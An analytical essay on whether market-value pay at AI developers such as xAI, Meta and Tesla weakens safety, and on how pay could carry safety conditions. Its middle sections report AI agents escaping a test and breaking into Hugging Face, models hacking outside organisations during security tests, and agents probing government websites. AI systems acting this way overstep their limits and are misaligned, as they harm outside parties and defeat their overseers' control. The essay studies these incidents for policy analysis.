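The result also depends on how sensitive Tesla's shares are assumed to be to the market. If they normally moved only as much as the index, the abnormal return on the day of the verdict would be −0.2% instead of +1.4%. The market's fall that day followed a weak US jobs report, and its rise in December 2023 came as the Federal Reserve signalled interest rate cuts, neither of which was related to car safety.

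A small reaction would make financial sense in each case. Tesla could carry out both recalls with software updates, which cost far less than replacing parts. The verdict, which Tesla planned to appeal, equalled about 0.02% of the company's market value of nearly $1 trillion. Even 100 similar verdicts would have cost about $24 billion, or 2.5% of that value.

On the first trading day after the verdict, Tesla announced an interim stock award for Musk worth about $29 billion, and its shares rose 2.2% while the S&P 500 rose 1.5%. If investors thought the award made Musk more likely to stay, the shares could have risen even if the verdict still worried them.

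Tesla's record therefore offers weak support for the idea that an executive must avoid ordinary safety failures to reach a market-value target. It offers little evidence about the effect of a much worse failure, such as a fault that forced Tesla to take every robotaxi off the road.

### How one crash ended Cruise's robotaxis

A safety failure can become expensive when a regulator stops the product, as happened to Cruise, a robotaxi company mostly owned by General Motors. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

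Three weeks after the crash, California suspended Cruise's permits to run driverless cars. The state's motor vehicle department accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its technology and of failing to show officials the full video of the crash. Cruise then stopped driverless operations across the country. Its chief executive resigned in November, and in December the company dismissed nine other leaders and cut about a quarter of its staff.

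Cruise's own share valuation is a better measure of the damage than GM's share price, because GM published its quarterly results on the day of the suspension, during a costly strike. Cruise had no publicly traded shares, but it set a price for the stock its employees held. Early in 2024, it cut that price from $24.27 to $11.80, a fall of 51%. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on the business.

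Cruise was also losing a lot of money and competing against Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, so the crash may not have been the only reason it failed. The timing still suggests that the crash and Cruise's handling of it caused most of the damage to the company in late 2023. A Cruise executive with a market-value target would have lost any realistic chance of reaching it.

The Cruise case supports the argument that executives who need a high market value will protect the public's trust, with two qualifications. Much of Cruise's loss came from the regulator's belief that the company had withheld information, so the case gives executives a stronger reason to be honest after an accident than to prevent one. The loss also depended on the state's power to withdraw Cruise's permit. Tesla's driver-assistance software needed no comparable permit because a human driver remained responsible for the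 car.

In June 2026, within days of the public release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, citing national security, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). No accident prompted the order, but it showed developers that a government worried about a model's abilities could take it off the market.

### What private valuations can tell us

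OpenAI and Anthropic have no publicly traded shares, so nobody can run an event study on them. Investors set a value only when a company raises money, which may happen months after an incident. By then the company's revenue, products and prospects have also changed.

OpenAI was worth $852 billion in March 2026. By late September it was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters carried in *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation* (2026). That would be 64% more than in March.

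In those months OpenAI had the most serious run of safety incidents in the industry. In July its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI paused some training in August, then paused more in September and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The report of the $1.4 trillion valuation came a day after the news that OpenAI had shelved the model.

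Revenue growth is the obvious alternative explanation. OpenAI's annualised revenue was a little over $20 billion in 2025. Citing unnamed sources, Axios reported in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) that it had more than tripled by late September 2026, but OpenAI did not confirm the figure.

On these figures, OpenAI's revenue grew much faster than its valuation. In March investors paid up to $43 for each dollar of the previous year's revenue, and at the $1.4 trillion OpenAI was asking for, they would pay about $20 for each dollar of current revenue. Fear of accidents or regulation could explain part of that fall. But investors usually pay less per dollar of revenue as a company grows and has less room to expand, and the March ratio would be lower if it used March revenue. The valuation therefore shows only that any cost of the incidents was too small to stop OpenAI's value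 from rising. Investors may also agree to less than $1.4 trillion.

xAI's valuation rose during a scandal. Around the start of 2026, its Grok model produced sexualised images of real people without their consent, including images of children, and regulators in several countries opened investigations. On 6 January, with criticism still growing, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion. SpaceX bought the company the next month, valuing it at about $250 billion.

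Musk controlled both SpaceX and xAI, so that price is weak evidence of what independent investors thought. The funding round is better evidence, although the investors may have agreed to its terms before the scandal broke. Musk then held the award that gave him more stock whenever xAI's valuation reached a new target. If investors kept raising the valuation despite a public safety failure, the award gave him little reason to prevent another.

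### Safety ratings before and after the awards

Low safety ratings at companies with market-value pay can support the critics only if the ratings came after the pay plans. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has published several editions of its safety ratings, so we can compare the same companies before and after the pay awards.

The table combines grades from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) with the institute's later grades. In each edition of the index, a panel of AI and governance experts grades companies on matters such as testing, published safety plans, harm already caused and protection for whistleblowers. The highest possible score is 4.3. The table counts only pay awards that depend on total market value or, like Meta's options, require a very large rise in the share price.

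| Company | Start of such pay | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change in score over the year |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Meta | March 2026 | D (1.06) | D | D+ (1.32) | +0.26 |
| xAI | November 2025 | D (1.23) | D | F (0.65) | −0.58 |
| Anthropic | None known | C+ (2.64) | C+ | C+ (2.66) | +0.02 |
| OpenAI | None known | C (2.10) | C+ | C (2.28) | +0.18 |
| Google DeepMind | None known | C− (1.76) | C | C (2.01) | +0.25 |
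| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | None known | F (0.62) | D | D− (0.88) | +0.26 |
| DeepSeek | None known | F (0.37) | D | F (0.47) | +0.10 |

In July 2025, before Meta or xAI had granted these awards, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index* (2025) scored both companies well below Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and described large gaps in risk management between companies. The awards therefore cannot explain why Meta and xAI were already behind.

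The December 2025 grades also provide little evidence about the effect of the awards, because the institute published them only a week after xAI granted Musk its award and three months before Meta granted its options. Kulp (2025) noted in *It's 'kind of jarring'* that few companies scored above a C in any category. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *AI companies' safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (2025) reported the institute's finding that none of them had a robust strategy for controlling the very powerful systems they hoped to build.

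After the awards, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The two companies' average score fell by 0.16 over the year, while the average at the other five rose by the same amount. This apparent evidence against market-value pay depends entirely on xAI, since Meta improved as much as any company in the table.

Even the fall in xAI's grade may have causes other than executive pay. Between December 2025 and July 2026, grades also dropped at OpenAI, Z.ai and DeepSeek, none of which is known to tie executive pay to market-value targets. The institute added two indicators to the latest edition, one for how companies respond to major safety incidents and one for military use of their models. The first probably counted against xAI after the Grok images. The experts also found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

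Meta's improvement may owe just as little to its options. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, less than three months after Meta granted the options, and much of the work behind the new grade must have started earlier. The experts credited Meta with a more detailed safety framework, a document setting out how a developer will identify and control severe risks. New laws were pushing companies to publish more of this material. California requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*).

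The ratings also depend on how much a company tells the institute. Meta answered the institute's survey for the 2026 edition, but xAI did not. Two of the 37 indicators record whether a company took part in the survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 public statement on superintelligence, though a company could do neither and still test its models carefully.

The timing test rules out the 2025 and 2026 awards as a cause of earlier conduct, but not older stock holdings. Musk already had a large stake in xAI when Grok published antisemitic posts in July 2025, four months before his award there. At Tesla, the 2019 crash that led to the Florida verdict happened while Musk was still working towards the targets in his 2018 award. There is no evidence that the award contributed to the crash, and a driver using Tesla's software had died in Florida in 2016, before the award existed.

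As in the studies of stock options, an executive's existing taste for risk could also explain both the pay and the low rating, even if the award had no effect.

### Frameworks, pauses and promises

Ratings combine many judgments into one number, so this section also compares specific decisions. The table lists the companies that tie executive pay to market value first, followed by three of their main rivals.

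| Company | Published safety framework | Safety delay or pause in 2026 | Promises weakened or missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Yes, with more detail in 2026 | Delayed a Muse model | Weakened its pledge to pause |
| xAI | Yes, but its danger thresholds do not determine releases | None known | Missed its own May 2025 deadline for a final framework |
| Tesla | None known for advanced AI | None known | No comparable pledge |
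| OpenAI | Yes | Paused training twice and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Weakened its pledge to pause |
| Anthropic | Yes | Restricted Claude Mythos Preview and paused some training and tests | Removed its pledge to pause |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | No pause known | Weakened its pledge to pause |

Companies with and without a framework differ less than they appear to in the table, because most frameworks commit a company to very little. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Cohere is not known to tie executive pay to market value, so a company can have a weak framework without that kind of pay.

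Several of the gaps concern who can stop a release. Stelling and colleagues scored more than half of the companies zero on whether they had a senior executive in charge of risk, and seven of the 12 zero on internal audits. Many frameworks also describe pausing with phrases such as "may consider". At a company with these gaps, an executive who wants to release a model on time faces few written obstacles, regardless of how the board sets executive pay.

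#### Meta's delayed model

Meta is the most useful case for testing the critics' claim, because it granted its options before it faced a difficult release decision. In September 2026, Mark Zuckerberg said the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. So a company can grant executives these options and still delay a release for safety.

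The delay is limited evidence about the options' effect, because Zuckerberg has the final say at Meta and received none. The executives who did receive options might have recommended the delay, opposed it or had no part in it. Zuckerberg also mentioned the delay while arguing that the industry did not need to slow down, so he had a reason to present Meta as careful. Outsiders can't tell how long Meta would have waited if the same fault had appeared a year earlier.

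#### Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

The most extensive pauses were at companies that do not tie executive pay to market value. On 18 August, a month after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. The pause covered work to prepare its newest models for release. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026).

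OpenAI's second pause, in September, had no set end date. The Associated Press linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites, while other reports attributed it to the agent that reached a public chatbot.

Anthropic also stopped some work in August. It halted tests of hacking ability with outside partners after disclosing that its models had broken into three organisations' systems, and it paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

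These pauses delayed products or research, so they are evidence of commitment to safety. But counting pauses is a poor way to compare companies. OpenAI paused after a much more serious failure than Meta's, and a company that has had no known failure has less reason to stop. A company can also care about its market value without giving its chief executive a target for it. OpenAI was about to ask investors for at least $30 billion, so it might have paused partly to reassure them.

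#### Pledges to pause

The two groups differ even less in their record on promises. Anthropic had promised to stop developing more powerful models if it lacked adequate safeguards for them, but a new version of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

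Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported from the institute's findings that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also weakened their pledges. Three of the four companies had no known market-value award, and some explicitly made a pause depend on what competitors did. Competition explains this pattern better than executive pay does, because it affected all four.

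By June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had all said they would support a pause in developing the most advanced AI, but none had promised to pause before the others. They wanted several companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time under terms that everyone could check.

A company can weaken a promise without becoming less careful. Six months after removing its pledge, Anthropic still paused some of its work. It had also lost a Pentagon contract after refusing to let the US military use its model without restrictions. The institute's experts still criticised its military work, and with fewer written commitments, the company could more easily reverse the pause or the refusal.

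#### Who disclosed the test break-ins

The developers' responses to the test break-ins can be compared more closely, because Irregular ran tests for all four and each had to decide whether to tell the public. Hamit (2026) reports in *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* that Anthropic checked 141,006 of its past test runs after the Hugging Face incident and disclosed its three cases on 30 July. OpenAI disclosed a case from one of Irregular's tests on 4 August. Meta confirmed its own case the next day, after a news site had reported it, and promised to publish a full account.

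Google waited longest to tell the public. Irregular told it about the Gemini cases at the end of July, but the public learned of them on 18 September, after *The Wall Street Journal* had contacted the company. Google had informed the affected companies and the federal authorities. According to finanzen.ch's *Alphabet-Aktie im Blick* (2026), it saw no need for a public announcement because the model had caused no harm and had stopped once it identified the companies as real.

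Meta spoke up before Google did, even though Meta ties pay to market value and Google is not known to. This suggests that such pay is not the main reason for secrecy, but the comparison covers only four developers, and Meta may have spoken up mainly because reporters reached it sooner.

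## Can pay be designed to protect safety?

The awards at Tesla, SpaceX and Meta have no safety condition, but companies in other industries have tied executives' pay to safety for years. An oil driller, an aircraft maker and a software company have made safety or security a factor in annual bonuses. Bank regulators have gone further and made executives wait for their money or return it. Economists have proposed paying executives partly in something closer to debt.

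### Safety bonuses

Transocean owned the Deepwater Horizon, the drilling rig that exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010 and killed 11 people, nine of them Transocean employees. Managers from Transocean and BP were on board that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without a serious injury. The next spring, Transocean told shareholders that 2010 had been its "best year in safety performance" and paid its executives two-thirds of their target safety bonus.

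Safety made up 25% of Transocean's annual bonus. Half of the safety score depended on the injury rate and half on the company's own severity measure, which gave each incident points for the harm it could have done, from 1 for minor first aid to 30 for a death. Incidents across the fleet in 2010 came to 7,133 points over 40.4 million working hours, a better rate than the target. Even if each of the 11 deaths was scored separately, they added only 330 points, less than 5% of the total. The formula counted the deaths but averaged them with so many smaller incidents that they hardly affected the result, although Barr (2011) wrote in *Bonuses come first at Transocean* that the statistics ignored them.

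The formula would have paid executives 115% of their target for safety. The chief executive, Steven Newman, recommended cancelling the half tied to the injury rate because of the deaths, and the board's pay committee agreed, which reduced the payout to 67.4%. The same committee had cancelled the safety bonus for 2008, when two employees died, and the entire bonus for 2009, when four died. According to a letter from Transocean (2011), staff at the US securities regulator asked the company to explain why it had paid for safety in 2010 but not in those years.

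Newman's total bonus was $374,062, according to Claims Journal's *Transocean Executives Get Safety Bonuses Despite Gulf Oil Spill Deaths* (2011). By a rough calculation, $140,000 of that was for safety, or 2.4% of the $5.8 million that Transocean reported as his pay for the year. He and other senior executives later gave their safety bonuses, more than $250,000 in all, to a fund for the victims' families, as Dittrick reported in *Transocean executives to donate safety bonuses*.

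#### Boeing before and after the door-plug accident

Boeing added operational measures, including safety and quality, to its bonus formula only in 2021, after two 737 MAX crashes had killed 346 people. In 2023, these measures counted for 25% of the formula and financial results for 75%. On 5 January 2024, a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight. Dave Calhoun, the chief executive, declined a $2.8 million bonus, Fortune (2024) reported, and the board cut the value of executives' new stock awards by about 22%, to match the fall in the share price.

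Boeing also changed the formula for its commercial aircraft business, raising the weight of operational measures to 60% and limiting them to safety and quality, according to *How Boeing's Proxy Describes Current-Year Compensation Changes* (2024). The measures included less repair work on unfinished aircraft and fewer employee injuries. But another measure, delivering 737 MAX aircraft that Boeing had built before 2023, also brings in cash.

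Part of the executives' 2024 stock awards carried a true safety condition. By the end of that year, Boeing had to survey its employees' safety culture and set limits in the production system that would require a risk assessment before an aircraft could move on. Executives would lose 25% of these shares if Boeing finished both tasks during 2025, and all of them if it finished later. For Calhoun, 25% was about $1.8 million at the target payout. The board's safety committee oversaw progress, and its pay committee made the final decision.

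Executives could meet this safety condition however many accidents Boeing had, because it covered only two tasks. The number of shares also depended on cash flow, so if Boeing missed its cash-flow goals, executives would receive no shares whether or not they met the safety condition.

Boeing's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) shows that the company soon reduced the emphasis on safety in its bonus formula. For 2025, financial measures counted for 80% of the formula, slightly more than before the accident. The other 20% covered both safety and progress on business plans, and the pay committee scored it by overall judgement, without fixed weights. Under this formula, the new chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, received $3.93 million, or 131% of his target.

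Ortberg's 20% for safety and business plans was worth $600,000 at target. His target pay that year also included about $9.6 million of stock options, about 16 times as much. Their exercise price was 20% above the share price, so they would be worth exercising only if the stock rose by more than 20%. Boeing dropped such options for executives in 2026 and required executives to hold some of their new shares for two years after vesting.

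Boeing reports that it cut repair work on unfinished aircraft by 60%. The bonuses may have helped, but US regulators had also limited 737 production after the accident and helped choose the measures that Boeing had to improve before it could build more. Executives' 2023 stock awards, which depended on three years of cash flow, paid nothing, partly because the accident had slowed production. Those awards had no safety condition, but the regulators' limit on production meant that an unsafe product could still reduce executives' pay.

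#### Microsoft's security bonus

Microsoft linked executive pay to security after Chinese hackers read US officials' emails in 2023 and Russian hackers broke into the company's systems. Chief executive Satya Nadella asked for a smaller cash bonus for the year to June 2024 and got $5.2 million, about half of what he would otherwise have received. The board added a cybersecurity category to executive pay for the following year, Quartz reported.

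Security was one of three categories that determined 30% of Nadella's cash bonus, according to Fintool, a financial data service. If the three counted equally, security was worth $750,000 at target, less than 1% of his total pay of $96.5 million. He received 151.67% of target for the operational categories and a total cash bonus of $9.56 million, GeekWire reported. Within weeks of that bonus year ending, hackers used flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software to break into hundreds of organisations. A company can easily pay an annual bonus before anyone discovers an existing fault.

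| Company and bonus year | Weight of safety or security | Chief executive's annual bonus |
|---|---|---:|
| Transocean, 2010 | 25% | $374,062 |
| Boeing, 2023 | Part of 25% | $2.8 million, declined |
| Boeing, 2024 | 60% for the commercial aircraft business | $0 for Calhoun |
| Boeing, 2025 | 20%, shared with business plans | $3.93 million |
| Microsoft, year to June 2025 | Part of 30% | $9.56 million |

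Companies that tie pay to AI mostly reward its use. The pay consultancy Pearl Meyer reviewed 2,500 companies for *What AI Incentives Reveal About a Company's Strategy* (2026) and found 65 that did this, about nine of them with an explicit AI measure. Most wanted executives to adopt AI or make the business more efficient, though some included responsible use. Salesforce bases half of one stock-option award on how many tasks its AI agents complete for customers, according to Corporate Board Member's *The AI Compensation Challenge*. An executive with this award therefore gains from giving the agents more to do.

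### Waiting for pay, and giving it back

After the 2008 financial crisis, European Union rules required banks to defer at least 40% of senior staff's bonuses, and at least 60% of the largest ones, usually for four or five years. Banks also had to pay at least half of each bonus in shares or similar instruments. The United Kingdom went further in 2015 by requiring clawback terms that lasted at least seven years from the award. In 2010, the US Congress ordered regulators to write rules on bank pay, but the regulators never finished them.

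Deferring pay for years gives faults time to appear, and it means the company doesn't have to recover money an executive has already spent. But banks can respond to pay rules by changing other parts of an executive's pay. Stefano Colonnello, Michael Koetter and Konstantin Wagner found that when the EU capped bankers' bonuses, banks raised fixed pay to make up for it. They found no fall in risk-taking, although they called that evidence only suggestive. The effect of deferring pay is harder to judge because regulators changed many other bank rules in the same years. In October 2025, UK regulators cut the deferral period for the most senior bankers from seven years or more to four.

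Clawbacks can recover a lot of money. Employees of Wells Fargo, a US bank, opened millions of accounts without customers' permission while trying to meet sales targets. In 2016 and 2017 the board took back or cancelled about $69 million of pay from the former chief executive, John Stumpf, and about $67 million from the head of the branch network. But the board acted only after regulators fined the bank in September 2016 and the scandal became national news, even though a newspaper had reported on the sales pressure in 2013.

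At most US companies, the required clawback covers only pay based on faulty accounts. Boeing's also lets the company recover pay after certain kinds of negligence, particularly negligence that compromises product safety. An AI company could copy this policy, but its directors would have to be willing to use it against a chief executive who may have helped choose them.

A new employer can also cancel out a clawback. Boeing paid its new finance chief $7 million in cash in 2025 to offset shares that his previous employer had clawed back. Boeing's filing doesn't connect that clawback with misconduct, but an AI developer hiring a rival's executive could reimburse a safety penalty in the same way.

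Executives may also respond to a clawback by shifting to conduct it doesn't cover. Lilian Chan and colleagues found in 2015 that after US companies adopted clawbacks for faulty accounts, managers manipulated the accounts less but did more to raise profits by changing how the business ran, for example by cutting research. If an AI company could recover pay only after a public accident, an executive might focus on preventing visible accidents and neglect harm that victims cannot trace to the company.

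### Pay that works like debt

Alex Edmans and Qi Liu argued in "Inside Debt" (2011) that companies should pay executives partly in inside debt, such as deferred pay that ranks equally with what the company owes its lenders.

Suppose Northmere owes $40 billion in total, including $40 million to its chief executive. After a serious accident the company is worth only $30 billion, so it can pay 75 cents of each dollar it owes, and he receives $30 million. If he then gambles to save the company and its value falls to $10 billion, he receives only $10 million. In either case his shares would be worth nothing, and he would lose any bonus that is forfeited in bankruptcy. Edmans and Liu preferred debt to such a bonus because an executive who is owed money still cares how much the company is worth after it fails.

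Patrick Bolton, Hamid Mehran and Joel Shapiro (2015) proposed linking bank executives' pay to the price of insuring the bank's debt against default. If investors thought the bank had become more dangerous, that price would rise and the executives' pay would fall before any collapse. But the researchers explained that shareholders have little reason to adopt the idea if deposit insurance lets them gain from risk.

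UBS, a Swiss bank, introduced debt-like pay after the crisis. It paid part of senior bankers' bonuses in bonds that they would lose if the bank's capital fell below a set level.

This kind of pay suits AI companies less well than banks. If Northmere owed only $5 billion, an accident could cut its value from $100 billion to $20 billion and the chief executive would still collect everything the company owed him. Debt also gives him no reason to prevent harm that the company will never pay for. The earlier study linking such pay to fewer workplace injuries is encouraging, but injury claims cost those companies money, so the finding may not extend to harm that costs a company nothing.

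In 2014, William Dudley, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, suggested that banks hold back part of senior staff's pay for up to ten years and use it to help pay any large fine. Executives would then lose money even if the bank remained healthy, and colleagues would have a reason to watch one another. At an AI company, the withheld pay could go towards compensating people harmed by its models. The amount taken would still depend on a regulator or court finding the company responsible.

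### Cash for staff who judge risk

Safety staff at AI companies often receive much of their pay in stock. If they advise against releasing a model and the company's value falls, they lose money. Some AI safety researchers therefore propose paying these employees in cash.

Replacing stock with cash would have a modest cost if it covered only the people who test models and advise on their release. In 2024, mid-level researchers at the largest developers reportedly earned about $850,000 a year, roughly two-thirds of it in stock. At those rates, replacing the stock of 50 employees would cost about $28 million a year. Private companies already let employees sell some of their shares to investors, so these companies could raise the money.

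Safety staff paid in cash instead of stock may be less convincing when they raise an alarm, because they lose no money by doing so. Colleagues may also trust them less if the company pays them like outsiders. But a company that ignores a correct warning because the person giving it has no stock has a problem beyond how it pays safety staff. Cash also doesn't remove other pressures, since executives with large stock awards may still decide who gets promoted and whether to follow the advice.

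European bank rules already require banks to pay risk staff independently of the results of the business they check. In 2013, Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli found that US banks with stronger risk management before the 2008 crisis ran less risk of extreme losses. They measured strength partly by how much the chief risk officer earned compared with the chief executive. This supports giving risk staff more standing, but it doesn't show that they should be paid in cash rather than stock, because those risk officers often received stock too.

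### A tranche with a safety condition

Here is how Northmere's board might rewrite the tranche of 250,000 shares that its chief executive earns when the company's market value reaches $140 billion. The numbers are illustrative.

| Term | Original tranche | Rewritten tranche |
|---|---|---|
| Market-value target | $140 billion | Average of $140 billion over six months |
| Safety condition | None | Every model released in the past two years passed agreed tests before release |
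| Who certifies it | Nobody | An outside auditor that management cannot choose or dismiss |
| What counts as failure | Nothing | Releasing a model without certification, or an incident in which a model kills someone, does $100 million of damage or breaks into an outside system |
| Penalty | None | Half the tranche if Northmere reports the failure within 72 hours, or the whole tranche and an equal amount of earlier pay if it hides the failure |
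| Safety delays | Deadline stays the same | Deadline moves back by as long as the auditor considers necessary |
| How long pay is at risk | Until vesting | Ten years, with no sales in the first five |

The condition counts damage no matter who pays for it, including harm to people outside the company that would not affect the share price. The board would need a shareholder vote to waive the condition, since otherwise an executive could ask friends on the board for an exception.

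Extending the deadline matters more than cancelling the award after an accident. In the earlier example, the award was about to expire, and the chief executive could launch a faulty model and receive a tranche worth $34.6 million on average, or fix the fault and receive nothing. If the board only added a rule cancelling the tranche after an accident, which had a 5% chance of happening, launching would still be worth about $33.3 million to him. If the board instead extended the deadline, he could fix the fault, reach the target later and collect $35 million.

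Penalties are even weaker against rare disasters. If a disaster has a 0.1% chance of happening, a $35 million penalty costs the executive only $35,000 on average. The tranche should therefore also depend on tests before release, although tests are easier to manipulate than the number of people killed.

A founder may need a penalty that isn't financial. If Elon Musk values votes more than money, as Tesla's chair believes, the board could suspend his right to vote a tranche's shares until an auditor certified that Tesla had met the safety condition. He could still vote the shares he already owns. Those shares are enough to give him control of SpaceX, so this penalty would have less effect there than at Tesla.

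#### How an executive could game it

If an executive would lose the whole $35 million tranche whether or not he reported an incident, he could hide it at no extra penalty and might avoid the loss altogether. Under the rewritten terms, reporting costs him $17.5 million, and getting caught hiding it costs $70 million. Hiding it has a lower expected cost than reporting only if the chance of discovery is below 25%.

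He might keep that chance low by not monitoring Northmere's AI agents closely. The auditor would therefore need to check the company's monitoring as well as its list of incidents. The US Government Accountability Office warned in 2012 that rewarding workers for low injury rates can discourage them from reporting injuries. An AI company that extended the safety penalty to all its engineers could similarly discourage them from reporting incidents.

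Executives could also get around the condition by using easy tests. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 10,000 tasks. A test of 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of missing the fault, while a test of 30,000 has only a 5% chance, so an executive who chooses the length of the test can largely determine the result. Executives could also test the model on familiar tasks, or call a risky new version a minor update that needs no certification.

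An outside auditor helps only if it can report honestly without losing business. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran an experiment, published in 2013, in which some factories were randomly assigned auditors who were paid from a central fund and faced surprise checks. Those auditors reported much more accurately, and the factories polluted less. AI developers could pay into a similar fund, because a testing company that depends on a few large developers for its income might otherwise hesitate to fail one of them.

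### The case against paying for social goals

Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita argued in 2022 that tying executive pay to social and environmental goals probably benefits executives more than anyone else. They found that slightly more than half of the S&P 100, the largest US companies, used such goals. Most of the goals covered a narrow part of what mattered to workers, customers or the public, so executives could gain by improving that part and neglecting the rest, as in the multitask argument. In nearly every case, outsiders also couldn't tell whether the goals were hard to meet or simply provided extra pay.

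Later evidence supports the second complaint. Adam Badawi and Robert Bartlett found in 2024 that only about 2% of large US companies missed all their social and environmental goals, while about a fifth missed all their financial ones. Easy targets are a more likely explanation for such a large gap than executives working harder on the social and environmental goals.

Other researchers have found benefits from adding social and environmental goals to executive pay. Caroline Flammer, Bryan Hong and Dylan Minor reported in 2019 that companies that did this reduced their emissions and became more valuable. In a 2023 study of companies in many countries, Shira Cohen and colleagues also found that emissions fell after such changes. Neither study proves that the pay caused the improvement, because a company may adopt these goals when it already plans to cut emissions.

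A safety condition that can only reduce pay avoids part of Bebchuk and Tallarita's criticism, because an easy condition gives the executive no extra money. An easy condition could still reassure investors and the public while changing nothing, as a survey deadline at Boeing might. Bebchuk and Tallarita's narrower point, that executives may neglect risks the condition doesn't cover, is harder to answer. If an AI developer's executives lose pay when a model breaks into an outside system, they may prevent more break-ins but give less attention to models that help someone design a weapon.

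### What shareholders and lawmakers have asked for

In November 2025, Tesla's shareholders rejected a proposal on sustainability measures in executive pay, with about 216 million votes for and 2.22 billion against, according to Tesla. Musk owned roughly 410 million shares. Even if he voted them all against the proposal, only about 11% of the other votes supported it.

At the same meeting, shareholders voted about 1.23 billion to 1.21 billion against requiring their approval before Tesla used a Texas law that restricts shareholder proposals. The law lets a company refuse proposals from investors who own neither $1 million of stock nor 3% of the votes, and it requires proposers to contact the holders of most of the shares. Tesla's board can therefore make it much harder for a small investor to ask for a vote on pay and safety.

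No shareholder is publicly known to have proposed in 2026 that an AI developer tie executive pay to AI safety. Investors have been more willing to ask for information. In 2024, about 37% of votes at Apple supported a request for a report on its use of AI. A proposal on pay would have little chance of passing at Meta or SpaceX, because Mark Zuckerberg and Musk control most of the votes at their companies.

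Six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. Published accounts describe no terms on executive pay, but the auditor and committee could certify whether a safety condition on pay had been met.

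The main AI laws don't regulate executive pay either. California's law and the EU's AI Act impose duties on companies and fine those that break them. The AI rule that comes closest to regulating pay is a line in the EU's 2025 code of practice for developers of general-purpose models, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act. The line describes one example of a healthy risk culture: incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking by the staff who assess and reduce a model's dangers. It doesn't mention stock awards or the chief executive's pay. xAI signed the part of the code that contains this line, and Meta refused to sign any of the code.
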